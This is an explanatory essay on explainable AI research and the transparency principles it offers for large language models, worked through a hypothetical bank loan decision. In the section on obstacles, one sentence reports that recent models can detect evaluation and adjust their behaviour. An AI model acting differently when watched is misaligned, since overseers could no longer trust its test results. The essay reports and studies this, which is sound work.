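# Explainable AI research as a source of transparency principles for large language models

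## What explainable AI is and why it is consulted about language models

Explainable AI, or XAI, is the field that develops and tests ways of making AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers build models that a person can follow unaided, while others design ways to explain models that nobody can follow, or test whether the explanations help. Much of this work predates large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks with billions of parameters that developers train to predict text and then adapt to follow instructions. Lawyers, regulators and developers still turn to XAI when deciding what the makers and users of an LLM should explain, because the field already has definitions, methods and test results.

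### From rule traces to the DARPA programme

Early AI systems mostly reasoned from explicit rules and could print their steps. MYCIN, an early 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Gunning and Aha recall in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that such traces fell short of what users needed, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not in itself an explanation. The systems also proved too brittle for real-world problems.

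Machine learning replaced the rules with parameters, which are numbers set during training rather than by a programmer. A deep neural network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and the parameters determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 publications, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) trace the "black box" reputation of these networks to their hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

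DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded work on explainable AI through its XAI programme, which David Gunning led. The agency formulated the programme in 2015, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). Gunning briefed prospective contractors in August 2016. His slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), list six things a user wants to know about a system: why it did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two are plainly about a single decision. The others mostly concern the system's general reliability, which even a good explanation of one output does not settle.

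DARPA's research on explainable AI ran from May 2017 to 2021. Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA wanted to judge explanations by how they helped the people using them, which required experiments with human subjects. Turek puts the number of participants at 12,700 in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Academic interest grew over the same years. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched the Scopus publication database in December 2019 and found that work on explaining models had spread through the research community only from 2017.

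### How a language model produces an answer

In a hypothetical case, a bank gives a language model a loan file of 600 tokens (words or parts of words) and asks it whether to lend. The model outputs "decline" and a paragraph of reasons.

The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises these lists layer by layer so that each reflects the tokens around it, because "40,000" means something different after "income" than after "debt". It does this through attention, the core of the transformer, the network design behind most current LLMs. For every token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are also lists of numbers. It compares the token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, converts the results into weights that add up to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (Atakishiyev, Babiker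 and colleagues, 2025) gives the operation as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a query, and softmax produces the weights.

After the last layer the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the calculation again for the token after that. If x is the loan file and y₁ to yₘ are the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

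P(y₁ … yₘ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₘ | x, y₁ … yₘ₋₁)

This makes decisions harder to explain in two ways. The first is that the output can depend on chance. Suppose the network gives "decline" a probability of 0.8 and "approve" 0.2. Software that always picks the most likely token will decline every time, but software that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities will approve the same applicant in about one run in five. With sampling, an honest answer to "why was I declined?" would have to mention chance.

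The other is that the model gives its decision before its reasons, so it computes the reasons from text that already includes "decline". If it had sampled "approve" instead, it would very likely have written an equally fluent paragraph in favour of lending.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

An applicant who asks the bank for an explanation may not get one, for several different reasons. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) summarises three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016. Some opacity is intentional, because a firm is protecting its intellectual property. Some arises because the public lacks technical skill. The rest arises because certain methods, including deep learning, are hard for anyone to interpret.

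The remedies differ. Disclosure ends secrecy, if someone can compel it. Education helps with the lack of skill, as do independent experts who advise the people affected. *The Tyranny of Data?* proposes dealing with complexity by switching to a model that people can interpret, possibly with some loss of accuracy.

COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, is opaque almost entirely because it is kept secret. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that any reviewer with statistical training could assess its reasoning if the company gave them access. The loan model would remain opaque even if its developer published every parameter, because an expert could read all of the numbers and still not know why the file produced "decline". *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) likewise attributes the opacity of large models in general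 to their mathematical complexity as well as to secrecy or poor documentation.

How opaque a system is also depends on who is trying to understand it. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) follows Burrell in separating what people could understand in principle from what they can understand in practice, and concludes that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both senses. It is hard to dispute that they are opaque in practice, but opacity in principle is more contestable, since researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to identify the computations inside trained networks.

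### What changed between classifiers and language models

Most early XAI methods explained classifiers. A credit-scoring model might take twenty fields, such as income and years in the current job, and return one number. A score for each field's influence on that number is a reasonable first explanation. DARPA's programme covered the classification of events in images and video, but its teams also worked on agents that learned to carry out simulated missions. In both areas, someone had fixed the task beforehand.

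An LLM has no such fixed task, since it accepts any text and returns text of any length. If the reasons in the loan example run to 100 tokens, a table of how much each input token influenced each output token has 60,000 entries, and few of those tokens mean much alone. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) reports that techniques built for classical models often fail to transfer directly because they do not adequately capture how attention and context shape the result. One popular technique fits a simple stand-in model to the complicated one and explains the stand-in. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) warns that such explanations become brittle as the number of dimensions rises.

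Size and format are only part of the difficulty. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) lists obstacles, some of which still apply more than others.

The 2023 list begins with unpredictable capabilities. Nobody, including the developer, can fully anticipate what an LLM will do until someone tries it. A provider's update can also change its answers without notice, so a bank that tested its model in March may be running a different one by June. The problem still holds for recent models, and Atakishiyev and colleagues find it unclear what gives them their new abilities. Rost adds a problem that the 2023 list doesn't include. Recent models can detect that someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, which makes test results weaker evidence than they used to be.

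The size of the models and their training data also remains an obstacle. In 2019, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues were worried about models with millions of parameters. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes models with hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, and training sets too large and varied for anyone to audit exhaustively.

Proprietary ownership now limits transparency for only some models. Liao and Vaughan complained that most powerful models came from companies that let outsiders only submit text and see the output. GPT-5 and Gemini are still proprietary, but Atakishiyev and colleagues also list open models such as Meta's LLaMA family and DeepSeek-R1. A bank that runs an open model can inspect its parameters, but inspecting them does not show what was in the training data or make the model less complex.

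Applications with several components have probably become a bigger problem for explanation. The bank's system might retrieve its lending policy from a database, pass it to the model along with the file, and run the answer through a filter. If the policy document were outdated, an explanation of the model alone would not reveal it. Atakishiyev and colleagues see significant progress in areas including this kind of retrieval and the use of LLMs as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

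It is harder to judge whether the public still holds mistaken beliefs about language models. Liao and Vaughan relied on studies from 2023 or earlier, and three more years of experience with chatbots may have corrected some errors. But fluent language, the cause they pointed to, still makes people likely to credit a model with human qualities. They also named commercial pressure to release products quickly. Rost's account gives little reason to think this pressure has eased, because the rules in operation for the most capable systems are the companies' own voluntary commitments, which rely on the firms under pressure to resist it.

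That leaves the many kinds of stakeholder, an obstacle that no technical advance will remove.

### Four people with questions about one loan

The applicant wants to know whether the file contained a mistake, what would have to change for the bank to decide differently, and how to contest the decision. The law may require the bank to give reasons, but reasons that the applicant cannot check or act on would be of little use.

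A loan officer must decide whether to follow a model's recommendation. An explanation helps the officer if it looks different when the model is wrong. If good and bad recommendations come with equally sensible explanations, the explanations do not help the officer decide.

An auditor is less interested in one applicant's file than in whether, across thousands of files, applicants who differ only in sex or postcode get different answers. A developer wants to know which part of the system produced a bad answer and whether to change the prompt, the training data or the retrieved documents.

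Turek divides the audience similarly. Developers want the finer details so that they can modify the system, end users want help with a decision, and regulators want to see that patterns of decisions are defensible. The applicant fits none of these groups well. DARPA aimed at the end user, who relies on the system's output in their own work, while the applicant is merely subject to that output. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues do count people affected by a model's decisions among its audiences. They also define an explanation relative to its audience, as the details or reasons that make a model's functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand.

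The literature uses "transparency" in two senses. Liao and Vaughan use it to mean enabling people, by any means, to form an appropriate understanding of a model or system. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call a model transparent only if it is understandable by itself. Good documentation and testing could make the loan system transparent in the broad sense, but it will never be transparent in the narrow sense.

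### Local, global, post hoc, faithful, plausible

A local explanation covers one output, such as "This file produced 'decline' mainly because of two missed payments in 2024". The applicant and the officer need this kind. The auditor needs a global explanation, which covers the model's general behaviour, such as "missed payments in the past three years raise the probability of 'decline' more than anything else in a file". Collecting local explanations does not automatically yield a global one, since missed payments may count heavily in one file and hardly at all in the next.

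An explanation is post hoc when a separate procedure produces it for a model that people cannot interpret directly. The bank could delete one sentence of the loan file at a time, rerun the model, and record how much the probability of "decline" changes. The resulting scores are a local, post hoc explanation. If the bank used a short checklist of lending rules instead of the LLM, it would not need this procedure, because the officer could read the rules.

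An explanation is plausible if it convinces its reader and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. Suppose the model's paragraph gives the applicant's low income as the reason for declining, and the officer finds this reasonable. Doubling the income in the file leaves the probability of "decline" at 0.8, but restoring the income and deleting the postcode lowers it to 0.3. The paragraph was plausible but unfaithful, although this test is evidence rather than proof, since Liao and Vaughan caution that altering a model's inputs can also mislead. Conversely, a table of 600 accurate influence scores might be faithful but not help the officer understand the decision.

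Older models had this problem too, but *Towards Transparent AI* argues that language models amplify it. Training rewards an LLM for text that reads well, and a convincing reason reads well whether or not it is the real one. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* warns that a plausible explanation can make a system's error harder to detect. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), the field's central challenge is still to produce explanations that are faithful, stable and useful as well as plausible.

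Anyone who consults XAI about a system like the bank's therefore needs to find out which of the field's principles still apply when the model writes paragraphs instead of returning a score, and which XAI methods, if any, can meet those principles in a model of this size.

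## Principles that can be drawn from the surveys

Surveys of explainable AI are written mainly to sort methods, but sorting them requires deciding what counts as an explanation, whom it serves and how to tell a good one from a bad one. Those decisions are useful to banks as well as researchers.

### An explanation is for somebody

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explanation in terms of its audience. They start from Gunning's account of XAI as a set of techniques that let people understand, appropriately trust and manage AI systems, but object that it leaves out other purposes, such as fairness. They then add the audience to the Cambridge Dictionary's definition of an explanation, because whether details or reasons make something clear depends on who receives them.

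The survey also collects the purposes for which researchers wanted explanations, and finds that almost no two papers agreed on them completely. It groups these purposes into nine goals and matches each to its main audiences. The last column below counts the works cited under each goal, and some works appear under several goals.

| Goal | What it involves | Main audiences | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
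| Trustworthiness | Confidence that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 9 |
| Causality | Finding relationships that researchers can test for cause and effect | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Transferability | Knowing a model's boundaries well enough to reuse it | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Informativeness | Relating the model's output to the user's own decision | Everyone | 111 |
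| Confidence | Knowing how robust and stable the model is | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Exposing bias and allowing an ethical analysis | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Accessibility | Letting non-experts take part in improving the model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
| Interactivity | Letting users question and adjust the model | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
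| Privacy awareness | Knowing what the model may have stored about people | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

Far more works aimed at informing users or reusing models than at fairness, and only one dealt with privacy. The matching of goals to audiences doesn't list people affected by decisions as an audience for confidence, yet an applicant whom the model would approve on one run in five has an obvious interest in how stable its answers are.

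None of the nine goals is to help a person challenge a decision. Lipton (2016) had already complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that little published work addressed this. He suggested that a useful explanation for contesting a decision needs clear reasoning based on claims that could be shown to be false, and some way to dispute those claims and change the decision if they are. For example, an applicant could use bank statements to dispute "Your file shows two missed payments in 2024", but "Your overall profile indicates elevated risk" is too vague to dispute.

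### Six kinds of post hoc explanation

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues divide the field into models that people can understand by design, of which they distinguish three levels, and post hoc techniques for everything else. They sort the post hoc techniques into six types, all of which the bank could try:

- A text explanation puts reasons into words, as the model's own paragraph does.
- A visualisation draws the model's behaviour, for instance as a map on which files that the model treats alike lie close together.
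- A local explanation covers a limited part of the model's behaviour, such as its answer on one file.
- An explanation by example retrieves earlier loan files that resemble this one in the model's internal representation.
- An explanation by simplification replaces the model with a smaller one that imitates it, such as a short tree of yes-or-no questions.
- Feature relevance, which other authors call feature attribution, scores each part of the input for its influence on the output.

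These types overlap, because text is a format, "local" describes a scope and simplification is a procedure. For instance, deleting one sentence of the loan file at a time produces feature relevance scores that are also local, and the bank could print them as a heat map. Readers therefore can't tell from a technique's name how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers.

Readers easily apply a local explanation too broadly. Lipton gives the example of a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence the output. The map holds only for that image, and changing a single pixel may produce a very different map. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application to illustrate local explanation, and suggest that searching for bias calls for global knowledge.

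The word "interpretable" needs the same care. Lipton argues that it covers several distinct ideas, so anyone who claims that a model is interpretable should say which one they mean. If it means that a person could work through the whole calculation in reasonable time, a linear model with very many inputs may be less interpretable than a compact neural network. The bank therefore learns very little from a vendor's claim that a model is "interpretable" unless the vendor specifies the meaning.

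### Reasons that people can use

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) writes that XAI researchers typically rely on intuition about what makes an explanation good. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out how people explain things to each other.

His best-known finding is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of an alternative they have in mind, which he calls the foil. An applicant who asks "why was I declined?" may mean "instead of being approved", "when you approved me last year" or "when you could have offered me a smaller loan". The right answers might be low income, a new debt and a minimum loan size, respectively. *Explainable AI* (2017) points out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only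 needs to understand the difference between the two cases, which helps when the model has billions of parameters.

Contrastive explanations resemble counterfactual ones, which identify the smallest change to the input that would alter the outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes the two but notes that the difference is less clear when there are only two possible outcomes. A bank that only approves or declines loans can probably treat the two kinds of explanation alike. If it also chose among five interest rates, it would need to ask which other rate the applicant had in mind.

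Miller also found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes, with some bias in the choice. They prefer causes to statistics, so "applicants like you default more often" is a poor explanation unless it comes with the reason. Explanation is also social, since people adapt their explanations to what the listener already seems to believe.

All this evidence concerns people. Miller applies it to machines partly by arguing that people attribute human-like traits to artificial agents and so expect explanations in familiar terms. He focuses mainly on everyday explanations of particular events. His findings therefore apply more directly to the applicant and the loan officer than to an auditor, who may want the statistics and completeness that most people don't need.

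### Accuracy, limits and tests

The closest thing to an official list of principles comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency responsible for measurement. After a public workshop and a comment period, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, proposed the following:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
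- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it is sufficiently confident of its answer.

Separating these principles is useful because "explanation" sets no standard of quality. A wrong or unintelligible explanation would satisfy it, and a clear but false one would also satisfy "meaningful". The paragraph that the bank's model writes after "decline" meets both principles without any effort by the bank. Only "explanation accuracy" requires the paragraph to accurately describe the process that led to the refusal.

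Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A model may reject a loan applicant who would have repaid, but its explanation is still accurate if it identifies the outdated debt record the model used. That applicant especially needs an accurate explanation, because it points to the error.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates knowledge limits with a system that identifies birds. The system should answer that it found no bird when shown an apple, and that the image is too poor to name the species when shown a blurred bird. An LLM has no such natural boundary. If a bank uses one to assess loan applications, it will produce an answer even when a file is in an untested language or missing half its pages. A probability of 0.8 for "decline" is the probability that this token comes next, and the bank would have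 to compare such figures with the outcomes of past loans before treating them as the chance that the answer is right.

Explanations also need to be tested. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evaluation. At the most demanding level, real users carry out their real task. For example, loan officers decide on applications with and without the explanations, and the researcher compares the results. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by people are an important baseline. A cheaper experiment gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an input and an explanation, or saying what would have to change to reverse that output. The cheapest kind involves no people and scores explanations by a proxy, such as the number of input features they use. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxies most appropriate once human experiments have validated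 them.

Researchers seldom follow that advice. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) analysed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. They found that 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. These percentages are approximate because the researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to read the papers, and they agreed with it 88% of the time when they answered 25 of its questions themselves. They also left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common. Practice looks little better in their separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, of whom about eight either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

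### Seven principles and what they ask of the bank

The list below combines requirements from several of these works and does not appear in any of them. The right-hand column applies each requirement to the loan example. The preference for interpretable models comes from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. According to Phillips and colleagues, she argues that people should use a black box for a high-stakes decision only if they have shown that no interpretable model is as accurate.

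| Principle | Main sources | What it requires of the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Audience and purpose first | Barredo Arrieta and colleagues; Miller | Write down what the applicant, loan officer, auditor and developer each need to do with an explanation, then choose the method. |
| Stated scope | Doshi-Velez and Kim; Lipton | Label each explanation as covering one file or the model's general behaviour, give the model version, and say whether it covers the retrieved policy and the output filter. |
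| Faithfulness | Phillips and colleagues | Do not send the model's paragraph as the reason for a refusal unless tests on altered files support it. |
| Intelligibility | Phillips and colleagues; Miller | Give the applicant one or two reasons in ordinary words that answer the question the applicant asked. |
| Stated limits | Phillips and colleagues | Pass files unlike those in the tests to a person, and disclose when another run could produce a different answer. |
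| Tested explanations | Doshi-Velez and Kim; Moshkovitz and colleagues | Measure whether loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes with the explanations than without them. |
| Preference for interpretable models where stakes are high | Rudin, as reported by Phillips and colleagues | Compare the language model with a simple scorecard on past loans, and keep the scorecard unless the language model is more accurate. |

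Some of these principles have stronger support than others. Faithfulness, intelligibility and limits come almost directly from the NIST report, but the preference for interpretable models is disputed, since other researchers hold that such models are usually somewhat less accurate. Simple models are already used in lending. Lipton cites a technical report in which FICO, the US credit-scoring company, gives interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a basic statistical method.

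The seven principles do not include one of the four NIST principles, that a system should supply an explanation at all. The surveys are much less helpful on whether a system should explain than on how to explain well.

### From sorting methods to owing explanations

The bank can use a taxonomy to distinguish feature relevance from explanation by example, but not to establish whether the applicant is entitled to either. The nine goals have the same limitation. Fourteen works on fairness show that researchers were pursuing it, but no number of such works would show that a lender owes fairness to anyone.

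Phillips and colleagues avoid this leap. They accept that some AI systems may need no explanation, and apply their principles only to systems for which someone intends or requires one. Doshi-Velez and Kim say explanation is unnecessary when unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and validated the system so well in practice that they trust it despite its imperfections. A bank that claimed the second exemption for its loan model would have a weak case, because Doshi-Velez and Kim call for explanation where designers cannot fully specify what they want, and one of their examples is a loan classifier that is supposed to be fair.

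The audience and purpose of an explanation determine what a bank must provide once it has undertaken to explain a decision. If the explanation must make the decision clear to the applicant, a bank that hands over 600 influence scores hasn't explained anything to that person. If its purpose is to let the applicant contest a refusal, it must contain something the applicant can dispute. But a bank that never undertook to explain would not violate a definition by keeping quiet.

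The missing premise has to come from ethics or law. Herrera (2025), a co-author of the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, supplies an ethical one in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*. He reuses the survey's definition for language models but adds that explanation has a moral function as well as an intellectual one. He gives the example of an applicant refused credit, and argues that in such an unequal relationship an explanation protects the applicant's dignity, autonomy and right to challenge the outcome.

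Anyone who accepts that premise can use the seven principles to say what the duty consists of, but the principles can still be read as sound advice on technique without it. The earlier survey is consistent with this reading, since it treats fairness, accountability and privacy as additions to explainability, within a wider set of commitments it calls Responsible AI.

### Where the principles conflict

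Of these principles, faithfulness and intelligibility conflict most often. Phillips and colleagues compare the problem to one faced by a neuroscience professor, who describes a finding in full to a colleague, in outline to a student and differently again to friends. An accurate account may be too detailed to be useful to its audience, but shortening it for clarity may leave it incomplete. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the measure of accuracy vary with the audience.

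That flexibility needs a limit. *A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (2020) observes that if one judges explanations by how people actually think, an explanation might not have to be factual, only satisfactory to the recipient. This would be a bad standard for a refused applicant, because a satisfying falsehood would end their complaint. Lipton warns against optimising explanations to please people, and notes that colleges and employers have used virtues such as "leadership" and "originality" to disguise racial or gender discrimination.

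A workable rule would let the bank omit reasons for a decision but not misstate them. The bank could give the applicant the two strongest of twenty reasons and keep the full list for the auditor, but it could not cite income if the decision was based on postcode. Omissions can still mislead if the bank leaves out the one factor the applicant would have challenged, so someone independent should check how it selects the reasons.

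If the bank's software samples its answers, a faithful explanation must mention the odds, and Miller's findings suggest that people will find such an explanation unsatisfying. Better wording can't resolve this conflict, so the bank would do better to have the software always choose the most likely answer.

A faithful explanation can also fail its purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a counterfactual explanation may describe a model's decision boundary perfectly and still be useless because it depends on changing a person's age or race. A loan applicant can't act on learning that being ten years younger would have meant approval, but a regulator could, so the bank should not discard the finding just because it doesn't help the applicant.

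Finally, useful explanations can harm the bank. Lipton describes how borrowers raise their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. Telling applicants exactly how to reverse a refusal encourages this. Phillips and colleagues add that explanations that are harmless individually may together reveal proprietary details. Both concerns are real, but a bank can also use them as an excuse, and neither justifies giving a false reason.

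### What surveys of language models add

Recent surveys have changed the categories considerably. *Towards Transparent AI* sorts methods by the architecture of the model. Encoder-only models such as BERT read a text in both directions and suit tasks such as classification. Decoder-only models such as GPT-4 predict each token from those before it. Encoder-decoder models such as T5 combine the two designs and suit translation and summarisation. The survey lists eight methods for each family, 24 in all. The bank's model writes its answer one token at a time, so it is most likely a decoder-only model, in which case two thirds of the methods were developed for other designs. The remaining eight were tested mostly on models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, which are far behind those in use now.

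The same survey separates post hoc methods from "prompt-time" ones, which get the model to write out its reasons as it answers. Prompt-time methods fit poorly into the older scheme, in which a separate procedure explained a finished output. When the model writes its reasoning before the answer, that reasoning is both a candidate explanation and part of the input from which the model computes the rest of its output. An earlier version of the survey classifies 14 of 24 methods as requiring access to the model's internals, so a bank that can only send text to a provider and read the reply cannot use them.

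Atakishiyev and colleagues use a simpler division, between local explainability and mechanistic interpretability. They also summarise two earlier schemes. One separates methods for models that developers train further from methods for models that users steer with prompts, and the other distinguishes explaining a language model from using one to write explanations. The local and mechanistic categories can overlap. *Towards Transparent AI* classes ROME, a mechanistic method for locating and editing facts inside a network, as local. An auditor who asks for a global explanation should therefore not assume that any study of the network's internals will provide it.

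So far these are new classes of method, and they don't change the seven principles. Herrera comes closer to adding a principle by proposing four dimensions for judging explanations from language models: faithfulness, plausibility, contrastivity and truthfulness. Faithfulness is already on the list. Plausibility overlaps with intelligibility, since Herrera's definition includes being understandable. Contrastivity, which he describes as showing why a model chose one class over another, is close to Miller's finding.

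An explanation is truthful if it agrees with outside facts or with the source text. Older methods had less need of this principle because they could attach a score to the field "missed payments" without stating how many payments the applicant missed. A paragraph written by a language model may include that number and get it wrong. The paragraph may even be faithful to the model's reasoning but untrue, as when the model misreads one missed payment as three and the paragraph correctly reports that it based its decision on three. As part of testing its explanations, the bank can check every factual statement in a refusal against the applicant's file, but a credit-scoring model would not have required this work.

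Moshkovitz and colleagues make two principles more precise. Their checklist for research papers includes whether any experiment could refute what the paper claims about its explanations, which is stricter than requiring that someone ran a test. They also want the designers of an explanation to specify who may act on it and what that person may change. For example, a developer can retrain a model, while a domain expert may only be able to impose a rule. The bank would therefore have to decide in advance whether a loan officer who sees a bad reason may overturn the refusal.

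They respond to the objection that the field is too young for such demands, and that useful methods came before theory in deep learning too. They argue that deep learning had a clear measure of progress because predictions visibly improved, whereas explainability research has no comparable signal. A bank therefore has good reason to distrust a method supported only by its novelty or popularity. In their survey of practitioners, 47.1% gave popularity as a reason for choosing a method and 29.4% gave rigorous research backing.

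They make one exception to faithfulness. A person who only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output may not need an explanation that reflects the model's workings. For example, a loan officer may find a reliable warning that the model often errs on similar files more useful than a faithful account of its reasoning. An applicant who wants to know the actual grounds for a refusal still needs a faithful explanation.

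The preference for interpretable models is the hardest of the seven principles to apply to a language model. Rudin co-wrote the 2026 paper, which repeats that such models are preferable where feasible but acknowledges that no interpretable design is known for LLMs. The bank can therefore follow this principle only by using another kind of model for the lending decision.

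## Models that can be understood without a separate explanation

A bank can follow the preference for interpretable models only if it can tell whether a model is interpretable. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe three levels of transparency, in their narrow sense of a model that is understandable by itself:

- Simulatability means that a person can think through the whole model. Size counts as well as simplicity, so a system of very simple rules fails if it has too many of them.
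- Decomposability means that a person can explain every input, parameter and calculation without additional tools, even if the whole is too large to hold in mind.
- Algorithmic transparency means that a person can understand how the model gets from any input to its output, and can analyse its behaviour mathematically.

Any simulatable model also meets the two weaker standards. A lending checklist with five questions meets all three.

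### Where a language model falls short

The amount of arithmetic alone makes it impossible for a person to simulate an LLM. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. A dense model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs about 140 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second without stopping would need about 4,400 years for a single token. The model has to process all 600 tokens of the loan file before it can output "decline", which would take the person about 2.7 million years. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave about 44 years of work per token.

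An LLM isn't decomposable either, because people can't explain its individual parts. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) points out that neurons, the network's individual units, activate in patterns that match no human concept. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a neuron helps represent several concepts at once.

Algorithmic transparency is less clear-cut, since anyone can look up the formula for attention, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues require more than a known formula. They count a linear model as transparent because people can understand its error surface, meaning how its error changes with its parameters, and can therefore work out how the model will act in any situation. Nobody can survey the error surface of a deep network, and training finds good parameters only by approximation. The bank therefore knows how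 its model calculates but not what it will output for a file that nobody has tried. By this stricter test, an LLM is not algorithmically transparent, so it fails all three levels.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of building black boxes and explaining them afterwards. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, so if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is wrong in one case out of ten, a refused applicant can't tell whether it is wrong in theirs.

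This argument is weaker against narrower explanations. The statement "Deleting the second missed payment lowers the probability of 'decline' from 0.8 to 0.4" can be true of one file without reproducing the model's behavior on other files.

Rudin also warns that an explanation can match a model's outputs while relying on different features. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS scores that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. A stand-in for the loan model could likewise rely on the applicant's postcode when the LLM had relied on income.

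Her most important claim is that interpretable models often cost nothing in accuracy. CORELS, an algorithm she helped to develop, searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the training error by at least one percentage point. For data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. This list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

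COMPAS is a weak point of comparison because experts designed it by hand, and it is opaque mainly because it is secret. The comparison shows that courts gain little from a secret formula, but not that three rules can match a neural network.

Rudin's evidence from credit scoring is closer to the bank's situation. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict credit default with a black box and then explain the model. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which sums a separate contribution from each factor, and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the FICO data. In an earlier project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while interpreting the results and correcting the data led to significant improvements.

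Rudin expects such results elsewhere because, when many different models fit a dataset almost equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Finding a simple model can take considerable computing and expertise, although CORELS solved the Florida problem in under a minute.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues hold that there is a trade-off between performance and transparency. Rudin objects that a well-known chart of this trade-off, from DARPA's 2016 call for proposals, had no data behind it and no units on its axes. She would put the burden of proof on whoever sells the black box. She proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists or, as a weaker measure, requiring organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

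### From tables to open-ended text

Rudin limits her claim about accuracy to structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and missed payments. She accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the inputs are pixels or raw sound. A token is more like a pixel than a column in a table, because the token "missed" means little without the words around it.

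Rudin gives one encouraging example from image recognition. Her colleagues built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with learned examples, such as a typical sparrow's throat. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks they derived it from, but it only had to choose from a fixed list of species. A model that writes contracts, translates letters and answers tax questions needs a great deal of grammatical and factual knowledge, and a rule list containing all of it would no longer be short. Rudin's evidence gives little reason to expect a simple model that does all these things.

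Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that LLMs have made it impossible in many fields to rely on inherently interpretable models, since "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree". This is convincing for reading and writing text, but not for lending decisions, which a bank can still make with a scorecard.

### Language models with sparse weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a language model's parameters readable. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights (parameters that connect parts of the network) and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

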